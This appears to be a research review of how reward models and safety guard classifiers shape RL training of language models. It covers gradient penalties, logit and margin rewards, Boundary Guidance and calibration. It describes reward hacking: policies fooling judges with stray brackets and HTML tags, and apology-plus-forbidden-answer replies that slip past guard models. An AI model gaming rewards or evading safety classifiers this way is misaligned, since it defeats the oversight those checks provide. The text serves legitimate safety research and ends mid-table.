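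Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks and compared seven ways of regularizing the discriminator. Spectral normalization worked best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, performing on par with two standard techniques that don't target the slope: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Regularization made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks. It mattered more on the harder tasks, and more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained agent.

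One of the seven methods, an entropy bonus, rewards the discriminator for less confident outputs, much as label smoothing discourages extreme scores. It was more fragile than the methods that act inside the network. Both the entropy bonus and training with no regularizer worked much better when the discriminator's learning rate was very low, and the best rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Slow training therefore seems to act as a regularizer too, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from keeping the discriminator from becoming too accurate too soon.

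This weakens the claim in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) that controlling the discriminator's Lipschitz constant seems essential. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalization of the discriminator appeared to improve stability and performance, but does not test this rigorously.

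### Flatness penalties for language models

Two methods from 2026 apply related ideas to language models, but neither makes the reward model smoother. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change the policy's objective to

average reward − γ · ‖∇(average reward)‖²

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours policies whose average reward changes little when their weights change slightly.

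Their argument is that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks. If two replies are very similar, their true quality should be similar too, so a large gap between their rewards suggests that the reward model is wrong about at least one of them. Suppose the rewards of two nearby replies differ by more than K, while their true quality can differ by at most D. The excess error in the reward model's preferences, measured as cross-entropy, is then at least

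2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · (share of such pairs)

where σ is the sigmoid. With K at 2, D at 0.5 and one pair in ten affected, the excess is at least 0.013. In a summarization experiment, the gradient's length and the reward model's error did fall together.

The penalty also worked better than a KL penalty in most of the experiments. The first two rows below show win rates against reference replies on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions. The other rows show accuracy on school maths problems after training with a small language model as the judge.

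| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller maths policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. Its gradient grew as the hacking began, so its size also served as a warning sign.

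With a saturated classifier, this warning could fail. If a harmful reply and all its neighbours score 0.9996, the rewards hardly differ and the policy's gradient is already close to zero, so the penalty has almost no effect. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, where the gradient's length would be misleading. They did not see this happen and knew of no reward with such maxima, but it seems plausible that a guard model would have them if it passes a family of harmful replies with high confidence.

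The second method, known for its "advantage sign robustness", comes from Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It leaves the reward model unchanged and asks how easily a small error in that model could turn a positive advantage into a negative one, or the reverse. The reward model's last layer computes w · h + b from a reply's internal representation h. The smallest change to the weights w that flips the sign of reply i's advantage is

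Δ = |advantage of reply i| / ‖h − group mean of h‖

The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. When ε is 0.2, a reply with a Δ of 0.5 keeps 60% of its advantage. A reply with a Δ of 0.1 gets a multiplier of −1, so training pushes it in the opposite direction.

The method perturbs the reward model's weights, not the text, so it does not limit the reward's slope. Multiplying w by 10 would make the reward ten times steeper, but it would also multiply every Δ by 10. Because the method sets ε from the distribution of Δ in each batch, ε would grow by the same factor and the multipliers would stay the same. In practice, Δ does overlap somewhat with smoothness, since replies with a larger Δ also tended to keep their advantage's sign when Ono and colleagues added noise to the reward model's input embeddings.

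The method had the highest win rate in five of six settings. With Pythia-1B on summarization, it won 60.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries, compared with 21.0% for a standard variant of GRPO. With a very weak KL penalty, the true reward collapsed under both methods. The method assumes that the reward model's errors are sensitive to small changes in its weights. A guard model whose errors persist under such changes would give a harmful reply a large Δ.

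### From pixels to sentences

Smoothing methods for images rely on a slightly altered image still being an image. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any token. A gradient penalty can make a guard model's score change gradually between the embeddings of two words, while the scores of the two sentences containing those words remain far apart.

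Gulrajani and colleagues avoided this problem by having a generator output blends of characters instead of choosing one, so the critic's gradient could pass through. But they generated only 32 characters at a time. A chatbot has to choose actual tokens, and reinforcement learning uses only the scores of its finished replies.

Smoothness can also make it harder to separate real sentences that are similar but differ in safety. "Cold remedies count towards the daily limit" and "cold remedies do not count towards the daily limit" differ by two words, but the first is correct and the second is dangerous. Suppose their representations are 0.5 apart. If the logit's Lipschitz constant is 1, the two logits can differ by at most 0.5, so when one sentence scores 0.5, the other can score no higher than 0.62. Scoring one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1 requires a constant of at least 8.8. A tight limit on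 the constant could therefore prevent a guard model from detecting the dangerous reply, unless earlier layers had already moved the two sentences far apart.

A Lipschitz limit would make sense only if the distance between texts reflected their meaning. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring this distance in a language model's hidden states, but they concede that it is hard to define. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so the support for language models comes from their experiments.

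A more practical target is to make the score stable under changes that shouldn't matter. For example, Feng and colleagues' refusal wording reversed many guard models' verdicts while the harmful content stayed the same. Training on pairs of texts that differ only in such wording would apply the idea behind adversarial training to real sentences, without requiring the score to be smooth everywhere between them.

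### A steady slope towards the wrong answer

Even a perfectly smooth critic can give its highest scores to bad outputs. Suppose the generated data lie at 0 on a line and the real data at 1. The function f(x) = x has a slope of 1 everywhere and is an optimal Wasserstein critic for these data. It gives the real data a score of 1, but it gives a score of 5 to a point at 5, where there are no real data. *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu, 2022) shows a similar case, in which a theoretically optimal critic gives its highest scores to points away from the real data. The gradient is still useful for moving generated images towards real ones, but the score doesn't measure realism.

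A GAN can recover because its critic keeps training. If the generator overshoots to 5, the updated critic learns to score those outputs as fake, and the slope reverses. Developers usually keep a guard model fixed while they optimize against it, so nothing corrects the overshoot. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the best generator against a fixed discriminator produces only the points with the highest scores. If a guard model rates text as safer when it contains refusal wording, a smoother score could make those points easier to reach, because each added apology would raise the reward a little.

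## Do raw logits and margins work better than probabilities?

Optimizing a classifier's logit instead of its probability avoids the flat ends of the sigmoid without retraining the classifier. But the logit has no upper limit, and the classifier was never trained to make large logits measure degrees of safety. Several related proposals use margins, but they change different parts of the system and solve different problems.

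### Three uses of the word "margin"

A margin is the distance between a score and the decision threshold. If the threshold is a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0, the logit is itself a margin, positive for outputs that the classifier passes and negative for those it flags. Using the logit as the objective trains the generator to push its outputs as far as possible to the safe side of the threshold.

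A margin loss trains the classifier to separate safe examples from harmful ones by a minimum distance. It does not determine how the developer later uses the scores.

Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, rewards the generator for distance from the threshold in either direction. An output that scores as clearly harmful gets the same reward for distance as one that scores as clearly safe.

### What the logit restores

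The slope of the logit with respect to itself is

dz/dz = 1

at every value of z. When the objective is the logit, the optimizer therefore receives the full gradient ∇ₓz. At a logit of 8, this is about 3,000 times larger than the gradient of p or log p. Rounding also does less damage, because bfloat16 keeps logits of 8 and 12 apart even though it rounds both probabilities to 1.

In reinforcement learning, logits help because they spread the rewards more widely. The logits of the four paracetamol replies have a variance of about 0.52, roughly 20 million times that of their probabilities.

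Taking the logarithm of the probability helps mainly with outputs that the classifier flags, not with those it already passes. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses a similar choice for models that learn to reach a reference answer. If the reward is the probability of that answer and the probability starts near zero, the model learns nothing. A log-probability reward behaves differently in this case.

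The most direct safety comparison comes from Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a guide to an open-source training library. Its developers trained small language models against a toxicity classifier and tried three rewards: the probability of the label "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw logit of "neutral". Training converged much more smoothly with the raw logit, but the guide gives no figures for the difference. With the logit reward, average toxicity on a new set of toxic prompts fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.170 to 0.151 for one with 6 billion.

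That reward used the logit of one label, which can be misleading when a classifier has two labels. Suppose one reply has a "neutral" logit of 5 and a "toxic" logit of −3, and another has logits of 9 and 1. Both pairs differ by 8, so the classifier gives both replies the same probability of being neutral, but the second earns a reward 4 points higher. Using the difference between the two logits as the reward avoids this problem.

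### What the logit costs

Suppose two safe replies have logits of 8 and 12. Their probabilities are 0.99966 and 0.99999, so their rewards are nearly equal if the reward is the probability. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy then increases the starting model's odds of giving the second reply rather than the first by a factor of only 1.0003. If the reward is the logit, that factor is e⁴, or about 55.

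The classifier's training gives little reason for a 4-point gap between the logits. Both kinds of reply were labeled "safe", and the cross-entropy loss differs by only about 0.0003 between the two logits. The gap could reflect a real difference in safety, but it could also come from a familiar phrase or from the refusal wording that misled the guard models in Feng and colleagues' tests.

The logit reward also values those 4 points as much as a change from −2 to 2, which takes a reply from a 12% probability of safety to 88%. This can favour the wrong policy. Compare a policy whose replies all have a logit of 4 with one that produces logits of −2 and 12 equally often:

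| Policy | Average logit | Average probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Half −2, half 12 | 5 | 0.56 |

Half of the second policy's replies are probably harmful, but it still gets the higher logit reward because the other half score extremely high. The logit has no upper limit, so a policy can keep increasing its reward by making safe-looking replies look even safer. Bounded rewards remove this kind of incentive.

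GRPO changes this comparison because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only the replies with logits of 8 and 12, they get advantages of −1 and +1 with either reward, as long as rounding and the constant ε have no effect. Switching to logits therefore adds little when every reply is safe. It matters more when a group also contains a harmful reply:

| Logit | Advantage with probabilities | Advantage with logits |
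|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.73 | −1.64 |
| 8 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| 8 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| 12 | +0.58 | +1.06 |

Both rewards discourage the harmful reply about equally. The probability reward reinforces the three safe replies almost equally, while the logit reward reinforces the one with a logit of 12 more than three times as strongly as the others. The differences that saturation hides in such a group may not matter. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a GRPO reward that keeps the probability. It combines a classifier's probability that a sentence is non-toxic with a measure of how well the rewrite preserves the original meaning.

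### Does the right order make logits good rewards?

*ThoughtProbe* (2025) argues formally for using logits as rewards. It treats the probability of the positive label as the chance that an output would beat a randomly chosen competitor under the Bradley–Terry model. That chance rises with the output's true reward, so the logits rank the outputs correctly.

Logits may not preserve the distances between outputs' true rewards. Suppose half the competitors have a true reward of 0 and the other half have 20. Outputs with true rewards of 5 and 15 both beat almost all of the weak competitors and almost none of the strong ones, so their logits differ by only about 0.03. The analogy to competing outputs is also weak for safety labels, because a label records whether a reply broke a rule, not whether it was better than another reply.

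Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that ranking responses correctly is enough to identify good ones, so they train reward models as ordinary binary classifiers. The sigmoid preserves that ranking, so their argument supports probabilities just as much as logits.

### How margin losses work

The hinge loss is the simplest margin loss. For a classifier with logit z, it is

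loss = max(0, m − y · z)

where m is the required margin and y is +1 for a safe example and −1 for a harmful one. With m at 2, a safe example with a logit of 0.5 has a loss of 1.5, and training raises its logit. Once the logit reaches 2, the loss is zero and the pressure stops. Cross-entropy would continue to push it upwards.

The hinge loss can therefore reduce saturation, because the sigmoid's slope at a logit of 2 is about 300 times its slope at 8. But the hinge loss is flat beyond the margin, so two safe examples with logits of 2.1 and 6 both have a loss of zero, and training does nothing to rank the safer one higher. The classifier's logit still changes with the text, so a generator can be trained to increase it, but the classifier wasn't trained to make changes above the margin reflect safety. The loss also doesn't prevent new outputs from scoring far above anything in the training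 data.

Reward models learn from pairs, so their margins apply to the difference between two scores. If r_c is the score of the reply that people chose and r_r the score of the one they rejected, the hinge loss becomes max(0, m − (r_c − r_r)). The usual preference loss with a margin is

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

where σ is the sigmoid. As Lambert explains, m can come from annotators' ratings of how much better the chosen reply is. When the scores differ by 3, the slope of the standard loss has size 0.05. With a margin of 3, the slope has size 0.5, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Unlike the hinge, this loss never becomes completely flat, and it encourages larger gaps instead of limiting them.

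*Llama 2* (2023), which proposed this loss for reward models, compared no margin with a small one, from 0 to 1 depending on the strength of the preference, and a large one, from 0 to 3. Margins improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner, and the larger one helped more, but it reduced accuracy on similar pairs. It also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and the paper warns that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such a shift. Adding a large margin to help a reward model distinguish between good replies could therefore make it worse at doing so.

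### Do they improve the classifier?

The gains in accuracy are small and inconsistent. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model with several losses and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies. The table shows some of the results.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Accuracy on safety pairs | Accuracy on chat pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
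| Standard preference loss | 93.8% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| Hinge | 93.3% | 92.6% | 94.1% |
| Squared distance from a fixed margin | 92.3% | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Cross-entropy on each reply separately | 87.6% | 94.0% | 74.9% |

The ordinary classification loss did best on safety and much worse on chat, possibly because it labels every chosen reply as good and every rejected reply as bad. Those labels fit pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, but not pairs in which both replies are reasonable.

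In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade the strength of each preference and used the grades as margins. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on one standard dataset. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found only minor gains from margins on pairs with strong preferences, where the scores already differed widely.

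### Do they improve the policy?

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show how well a policy will learn from it, but a few experiments also optimized against the reward model. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared its own method with others, including a margin loss. The researchers trained each reward model on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, which then scored the optimized replies.

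The margin loss made the reward model somewhat more robust to overoptimization in best-of-N sampling with up to 405 replies per prompt. It did not reliably improve the reward model's accuracy. With 400,000 training pairs, it raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.2% to 70.2% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 76.3% to 74.5%.

PPO was a harder test. Early in training, the comparison methods' gold scores began to fall while the scores from their own reward models kept rising. Gold scores held up better with the paper's own method, which also trains the reward model to keep generating text. This suggests that the features a reward model learns matter more than how far apart it scores good and bad replies.

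*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that reward models trained on graded differences in quality kept selecting better replies as the number of samples grew to 256. With standard reward models, quality peaked at 64 samples, then fell slightly for the smaller of the two models tested. This was again best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so the gain must have come from better ranking.

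Margins can also destabilize a policy's training when the training uses them directly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and computes the margins from the policy itself. Because the margins had no upper limit, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode. Computing the margins from a slowly updated copy of the policy helped stabilize training.

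All these experiments concern general preferences, so they don't show whether a guard model trained with a hinge loss would be a better reward than one trained with cross-entropy.

### Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt start from a system in which a filter checks every output before the user sees it. A generator trained only to avoid the filter can learn to write outputs that barely pass. These are the outputs on which the filter is most likely to be wrong, in both directions. Boundary Guidance therefore uses the reward

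R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a reward model's score for usefulness and t is the guard model's probability of harm. The second term is 0 at the threshold and 0.5 at either extreme. It deliberately pushes scores away from the middle, including towards "clearly unsafe", so that the filter can catch harmful outputs.

The method rests on a short theorem. Let U_pass(t) be the value of showing an output with score t, and U_block(t) the value of blocking it. The theorem assumes that U_pass never rises as t rises, that U_block never falls, and that the operator has set the threshold where the two are equal. If the filter always takes the better action, the value of the system is

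U(t) = max(U_pass(t), U_block(t))

and this is lowest at the threshold. Below the threshold, showing the output is worth at least as much as it is at the threshold. Above it, the same is true of blocking.

For example, suppose showing a safe output or blocking a harmful one is worth 1, and either mistake is worth −1. If the guard model's probabilities are accurate, showing an output is worth 1 − 2t and blocking it is worth 2t − 1. The system's value is then 2|t − 0.5|, the same V-shape as the reward. But if blocking is always worth 0, the value is flat above the threshold, and a clearly harmful output is no better than a borderline one. The theorem allows this too, since it shows only that moving away from the threshold doesn't lower the value.

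The assumptions don't require calibrated probabilities, but they do require that a higher score never mean a lower chance of real harm. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method could fail if a classifier is confidently wrong about some kinds of harm, because training might produce more of them. The subtly harmful paracetamol reply is an example. The classifier gives it a probability of harm of about 0.0004, so it earns almost the full 0.5. The theorem also describes a fixed policy, but training changes which outputs receive each score, which can change how reliable the scores are.

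### What the experiments found

Ball and Haupt trained four models with GRPO on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Llama Guard 2 supplied t, and GPT-4.1 rated the whole system, including the filter, from 0 to 3 for harmfulness and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. A blocked reply counted as completely harmless and completely unhelpful.

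Most of Llama Guard 2's scores were already extreme before training. After training, at least 97% were below 0.1 or above 0.9 for every model and type of prompt. The table lists harmfulness first and helpfulness second, and includes two ablations that each remove one part of the reward.

| Model | Before training | Full reward | Distance only | Usefulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.17 / 2.26 | 0.01 / 1.40 | 0.15 / 2.38 |
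| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.04 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.04 / 2.66 | 0.01 / 2.67 | 0.11 / 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 / 2.77 | 0.03 / 2.71 | 0.05 / 2.80 | 0.05 / 2.79 |

With the full reward, harmfulness fell for all four models, and average helpfulness stayed about the same or rose. On plainly harmful requests, however, helpfulness fell for the three larger models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it fell from 2.89 to 2.56.

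The last column makes it harder to credit the distance term for the drop in harmfulness. Training on usefulness alone reduced harmfulness about as much for the Qwen models, and only Gemma clearly did better with the distance term. This may be because the usefulness model already rewards safety. It belongs to the Skywork series, whose first version was trained partly on pairs that ranked refusing a harmful request above complying. The distance term can also vary by at most 0.5, while reward model scores often differ by several points. Doubling the distance term's weight changed the 7-billion-parameter model's results by only about 0.01.

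The distance term worked on its own for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything. A refusal usually scores as very safe, so its distance term is nearly at the maximum. Weaker guard models caused a similar problem. When the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma replaced Llama Guard 2, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

The effect of the distance-only reward also depended on the training algorithm. With PPO instead of GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, which was not statistically significant. This may be because |t − 0.5| hardly varies among outputs with extreme scores, and PPO lacks GRPO's normalization, which magnifies small differences.

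The results also depended partly on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the models trained on distance alone, harmfulness still fell for all four, but helpfulness fell for every model except the largest. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary across runs.

### Why the method needs a filter

Suppose a chatbot tells the user with a toothache that paracetamol has no daily limit, and the guard model gives this reply a 99.9% probability of harm. The reply earns 0.499 for its distance from the threshold, about the same as the correct answer. A filter would replace the reply with a refusal, but without one the user sees dangerous advice that the distance term did not discourage.

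Another ablation by Ball and Haupt shows that pushing outputs towards "clearly unsafe" can be risky even with a filter. Ball and Haupt rewarded replies with a higher probability of harm when a classifier labeled the prompt harmful, and replies with a lower probability otherwise. The filter blocked many more replies, 305 instead of 33 for the 14-billion-parameter model, but harmfulness still rose from 0.14 to 0.27. The models refused less and wrote more explicitly harmful replies, some of which the filter missed. One of these contained an apology, followed by a list of illegal online communities and an explanation of how to join them anonymously.

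The standard reward is less risky because it doesn't specify a direction, so a model can also earn the full amount by refusing a harmful request. But it gives the model no reason to prefer a safe reply to a harmful one that the filter will catch. Boundary Guidance therefore suits a model that always runs behind a reliable filter, but is a poor fit for one that may run without it, such as a model with published weights that anyone can download. Ball and Haupt leave open what happens when an operator trains with one classifier and filters with another, which could occur whenever the operator updates the guard model.

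## Do calibrated scores help?

Calibration makes a classifier's probabilities match how often its verdicts are right. For an overconfident guard model, this usually moves extreme scores towards the middle of the sigmoid, where the slope is steeper. But a classifier should be nearly certain about a clearly safe reply, so even a perfectly calibrated score can be flat.

### Temperature scaling

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid:

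p = σ(z/T)

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves every score towards 0 or 1. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples kept out of training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the standard reference for temperature scaling, found it to be the simplest and fastest of the corrections tested, and often the most effective.

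At a logit of 8, a temperature of 4 lowers the score from 0.9997 to 0.88. The slope with respect to the original logit becomes p(1 − p)/T, or about 0.026, which is 78 times the original slope. At a logit of 0, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, so the slopes at the two logits are much closer. Higher temperatures add little, because the slope at a logit of 8 peaks at about 0.028, when T is about 5.2, and then declines as all the scores approach 0.5.

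The four replies about paracetamol show what this does and doesn't change.

| Reply | Logit | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 7.6 | 0.99950 | 0.870 |
| Evasive | 8.4 | 0.99978 | 0.891 |
| Bare refusal | 9.5 | 0.99993 | 0.915 |
| Subtly harmful | 7.9 | 0.99963 | 0.878 |

The variance of the scores is about 11,000 times larger at T = 4, but their order is the same. All four replies still pass a threshold of 0.5, because dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign. A threshold of 0.9 would now block every reply except the refusal, so an operator who uses a threshold other than 0.5 has to reset it. Temperature scaling adds no information about which of the safe replies is better.

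Spreading out scores that are in the wrong order can do harm. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the original scores raise the optimal policy's odds of refusing rather than helping by 0.4%, while the scores at temperature T = 4 raise them by 57%. Temperature matters less under GRPO because it normalizes the scores. Moving from the original scores to those at T = 4 changes the refusal's advantage from +1.4 to +1.6 and the helpful reply's from −1.3 to −1.1.

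When the temperature T is very high, σ(z/T) is approximately 0.5 + z/(4T), which is linear in the logit z. Using the score as a reward then has the same drawbacks as using the logit.

### Why a calibrated score can still be flat

Suppose a guard model gives every verdict a logit of 8 or −8 and is wrong equally often in both directions. The fitted temperature then depends only on the model's accuracy.

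| Verdicts that are right | Fitted T | Score of a passing reply | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.026 |
| 99% | 1.7 | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 0.999 | 0.0009 |
| 99.97% | 1.0 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The more accurate the guard model, the less calibration does for the gradient, because it removes only the confidence that the classifier hasn't earned.

A side experiment by Liu and colleagues probably produced scores that were both calibrated and saturated. They tested nine guard models on GPT-4's responses to jailbreak prompts, and all nine had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0%. They explain that the attacks failed and GPT-4 gave clear refusals, which are easy to classify. If every verdict was right, an ECE that rounds to 0.0% requires an average confidence above 99.95%. That corresponds to a logit of about 7.6, close to the logits of the paracetamol replies.

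Calibration also constrains reward variance only loosely, and that variance limits how fast a policy can learn. If a classifier is calibrated on the policy's own replies and a share s of them is safe, its average score is s, but the variance can be anything from zero to s(1 − s). The variance is highest when the classifier scores every safe reply 1 and every harmful one 0, which is complete saturation, and it is zero when the classifier gives every reply a score of s. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that such a constant prediction has an ECE of 0 after calibration. The paper therefore compares judges by Brier score and log loss, which also measure how well a judge tells good answers from bad ones.

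### Corrections tested on guard models

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling on the guard models whose overconfidence they had measured. They fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, many of them harmless but alarmingly worded, and then applied it to all the other benchmarks.

They also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. The developer first gives the guard model an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each label. The method then divides the probabilities for real inputs by these baseline values and rescales them to add up to 1. With two labels, this amounts to subtracting a constant:

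new logit = z − z_blank

where z_blank is the logit of the empty input. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses the logits, while contextual calibration shifts them, so it can change verdicts. The table gives average ECEs in percent. MD-Judge classifies only responses.

| Guard model | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
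| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, but by no more than 3.3 percentage points. The exception was MD-Judge, which wasn't overconfident before scaling. Contextual calibration improved calibration on prompts for five of six models but worsened it on responses for most. Neither method brought any model's average ECE below 10%.

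WildGuard shows how a shift can go wrong. It gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe (a logit of 5.3), so after the correction, every prompt that had scored below 99.5% safe counts as harmful. Its ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on two sets of only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's prompts, most of which are harmless.

A third method, batch calibration, replaces the blank input with the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts. For most models, it did worse than contextual calibration on prompts, and Liu and colleagues suspect that uneven mixtures of safe and harmful texts distorted the average. On the two sets with only harmful texts, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9% and from 8.8% to 23.3%. Safety training would eventually produce the opposite imbalance, since nearly all the policy's replies would be safe.

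The temperature worked better when the labelled examples resembled the test data. Fitting it on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.5% to 16.4% on WildGuard's test prompts and from 11.1% to 8.6% on its test responses. Fitting it on XSTest had left the ECE on prompts almost unchanged and raised the ECE on responses to 13.0%.

Miscalibration on jailbreaks was harder to correct. Temperature scaling reduced Llama Guard's ECE on adversarial prompts only from 69.3% to 65.6%. No temperature can lower the confidence of a wrong verdict below 50%, so this method can't calibrate a guard model that misses most attacks. Temperature scaling worked well on Llama Guard 3's verdicts about the responses, where ECE fell from 20.8% to 8.8%.

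Larger corrections are possible for general-purpose language models used as moderators. *Safety-Flag* reports fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0, which cut the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest temperature. Scaling lowered its confidence, but it still flagged 85% of the harmless items, the same share as before.

A correction can make a classifier's probabilities more accurate but their slope less useful, or vice versa. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank response a 98.8% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration subtracts 4.4 from its logits. This would move a response with a logit of 8 to 3.6, where the slope is 77 times larger. A temperature of 4 gives about the same gain. But the correction worsened the model's average ECE on responses from 24.0% to 30.6%.

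A single constant also can't correct biases that depend on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues replaced real responses with a space, Llama Guard 3 gave this empty response an average safety probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. An empty response is harmless after any prompt, so the score partly reflected the prompt. If the reward is a logit, GRPO removes any part of this bias shared by all replies to a prompt, because it subtracts the group's mean. If the reward is a probability, GRPO can't remove that part exactly, because shifting the replies along the sigmoid also changes the gaps between their probabilities.

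Retraining can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models for semantic robustness, meaning stable verdicts when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Without further correction, these models were calibrated about as well as the original models after temperature scaling, or better. Retraining is more promising for an optimizer than temperature scaling because it can change which replies score highest.

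### Calibration on a moving target

A benchmark ECE describes calibration on one collection of texts, but a policy in training keeps producing new texts. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the test data differed from the training data. A guard model's calibration can also depend on which model wrote the text. On responses to jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% for those written by Llama 2 and 49.4% for those written by Solar, although each group contained only a few dozen responses.

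Optimization can make a calibrated score misleading because it changes which replies the policy produces. Suppose a guard model gives each of 1,000 replies a 0.99 probability of being safe, and exactly 10 of them are harmful. The model is perfectly calibrated on this set. But if the 10 harmful replies share a trait that the policy can easily reproduce, such as an apology followed by the forbidden answer, training may make that trait common. The new replies would still score 0.99, but far more than 1% of them would be harmful. A temperature fitted before training can't correct this, because it gives replies with the same logit the same score.

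*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a related argument about reward models. A reward model that can't represent human judgment exactly has to compromise, and the best compromise for one policy's outputs is generally not the best for another's. Even unlimited data from the earlier policy and unlimited training may therefore fail to produce the policy people would prefer.

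One response is to recalibrate during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses predicted gains as the reward for a model that proposes ways to improve other models. These predictions can be biased, and reinforcement learning tends to favour highly rated proposals that the predictor's records cover poorly. Training therefore pauses at intervals to carry out some of the current policy's top-rated proposals and add the real results to the records. For a guard model, the equivalent would be to have people label the replies that it currently scores as safest.

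Recalibrating on the policy's own outputs can also bring the saturation back, because accurate scores move closer to 1 as more of the replies are safe. Suppose a temperature of 4, fitted on data that are half safe and half harmful, turns a logit of 8 into a score of 0.88. Training then makes 99% of the policy's replies safe. If safe and harmful replies otherwise look the same as before, Bayes' rule adds log(99), or about 4.6, to every calibrated logit, and the score rises to 0.9986.

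### A calibrated judge as the reward

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a calibrated reward directly, though on maths problems instead of safety. Their company, FuturixAI, built the judge, a 26-billion-parameter "decision model" that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. They corrected its logit z with the formula

reward = σ(a · z + b)

which can both stretch and shift the scores. They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models, then kept them fixed while training Qwen3-1.7B. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the rewards mattered. For comparison, they applied the same correction to an ordinary judge based on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, reading its probability from the answer tokens as with a guard model.

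| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | ECE on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
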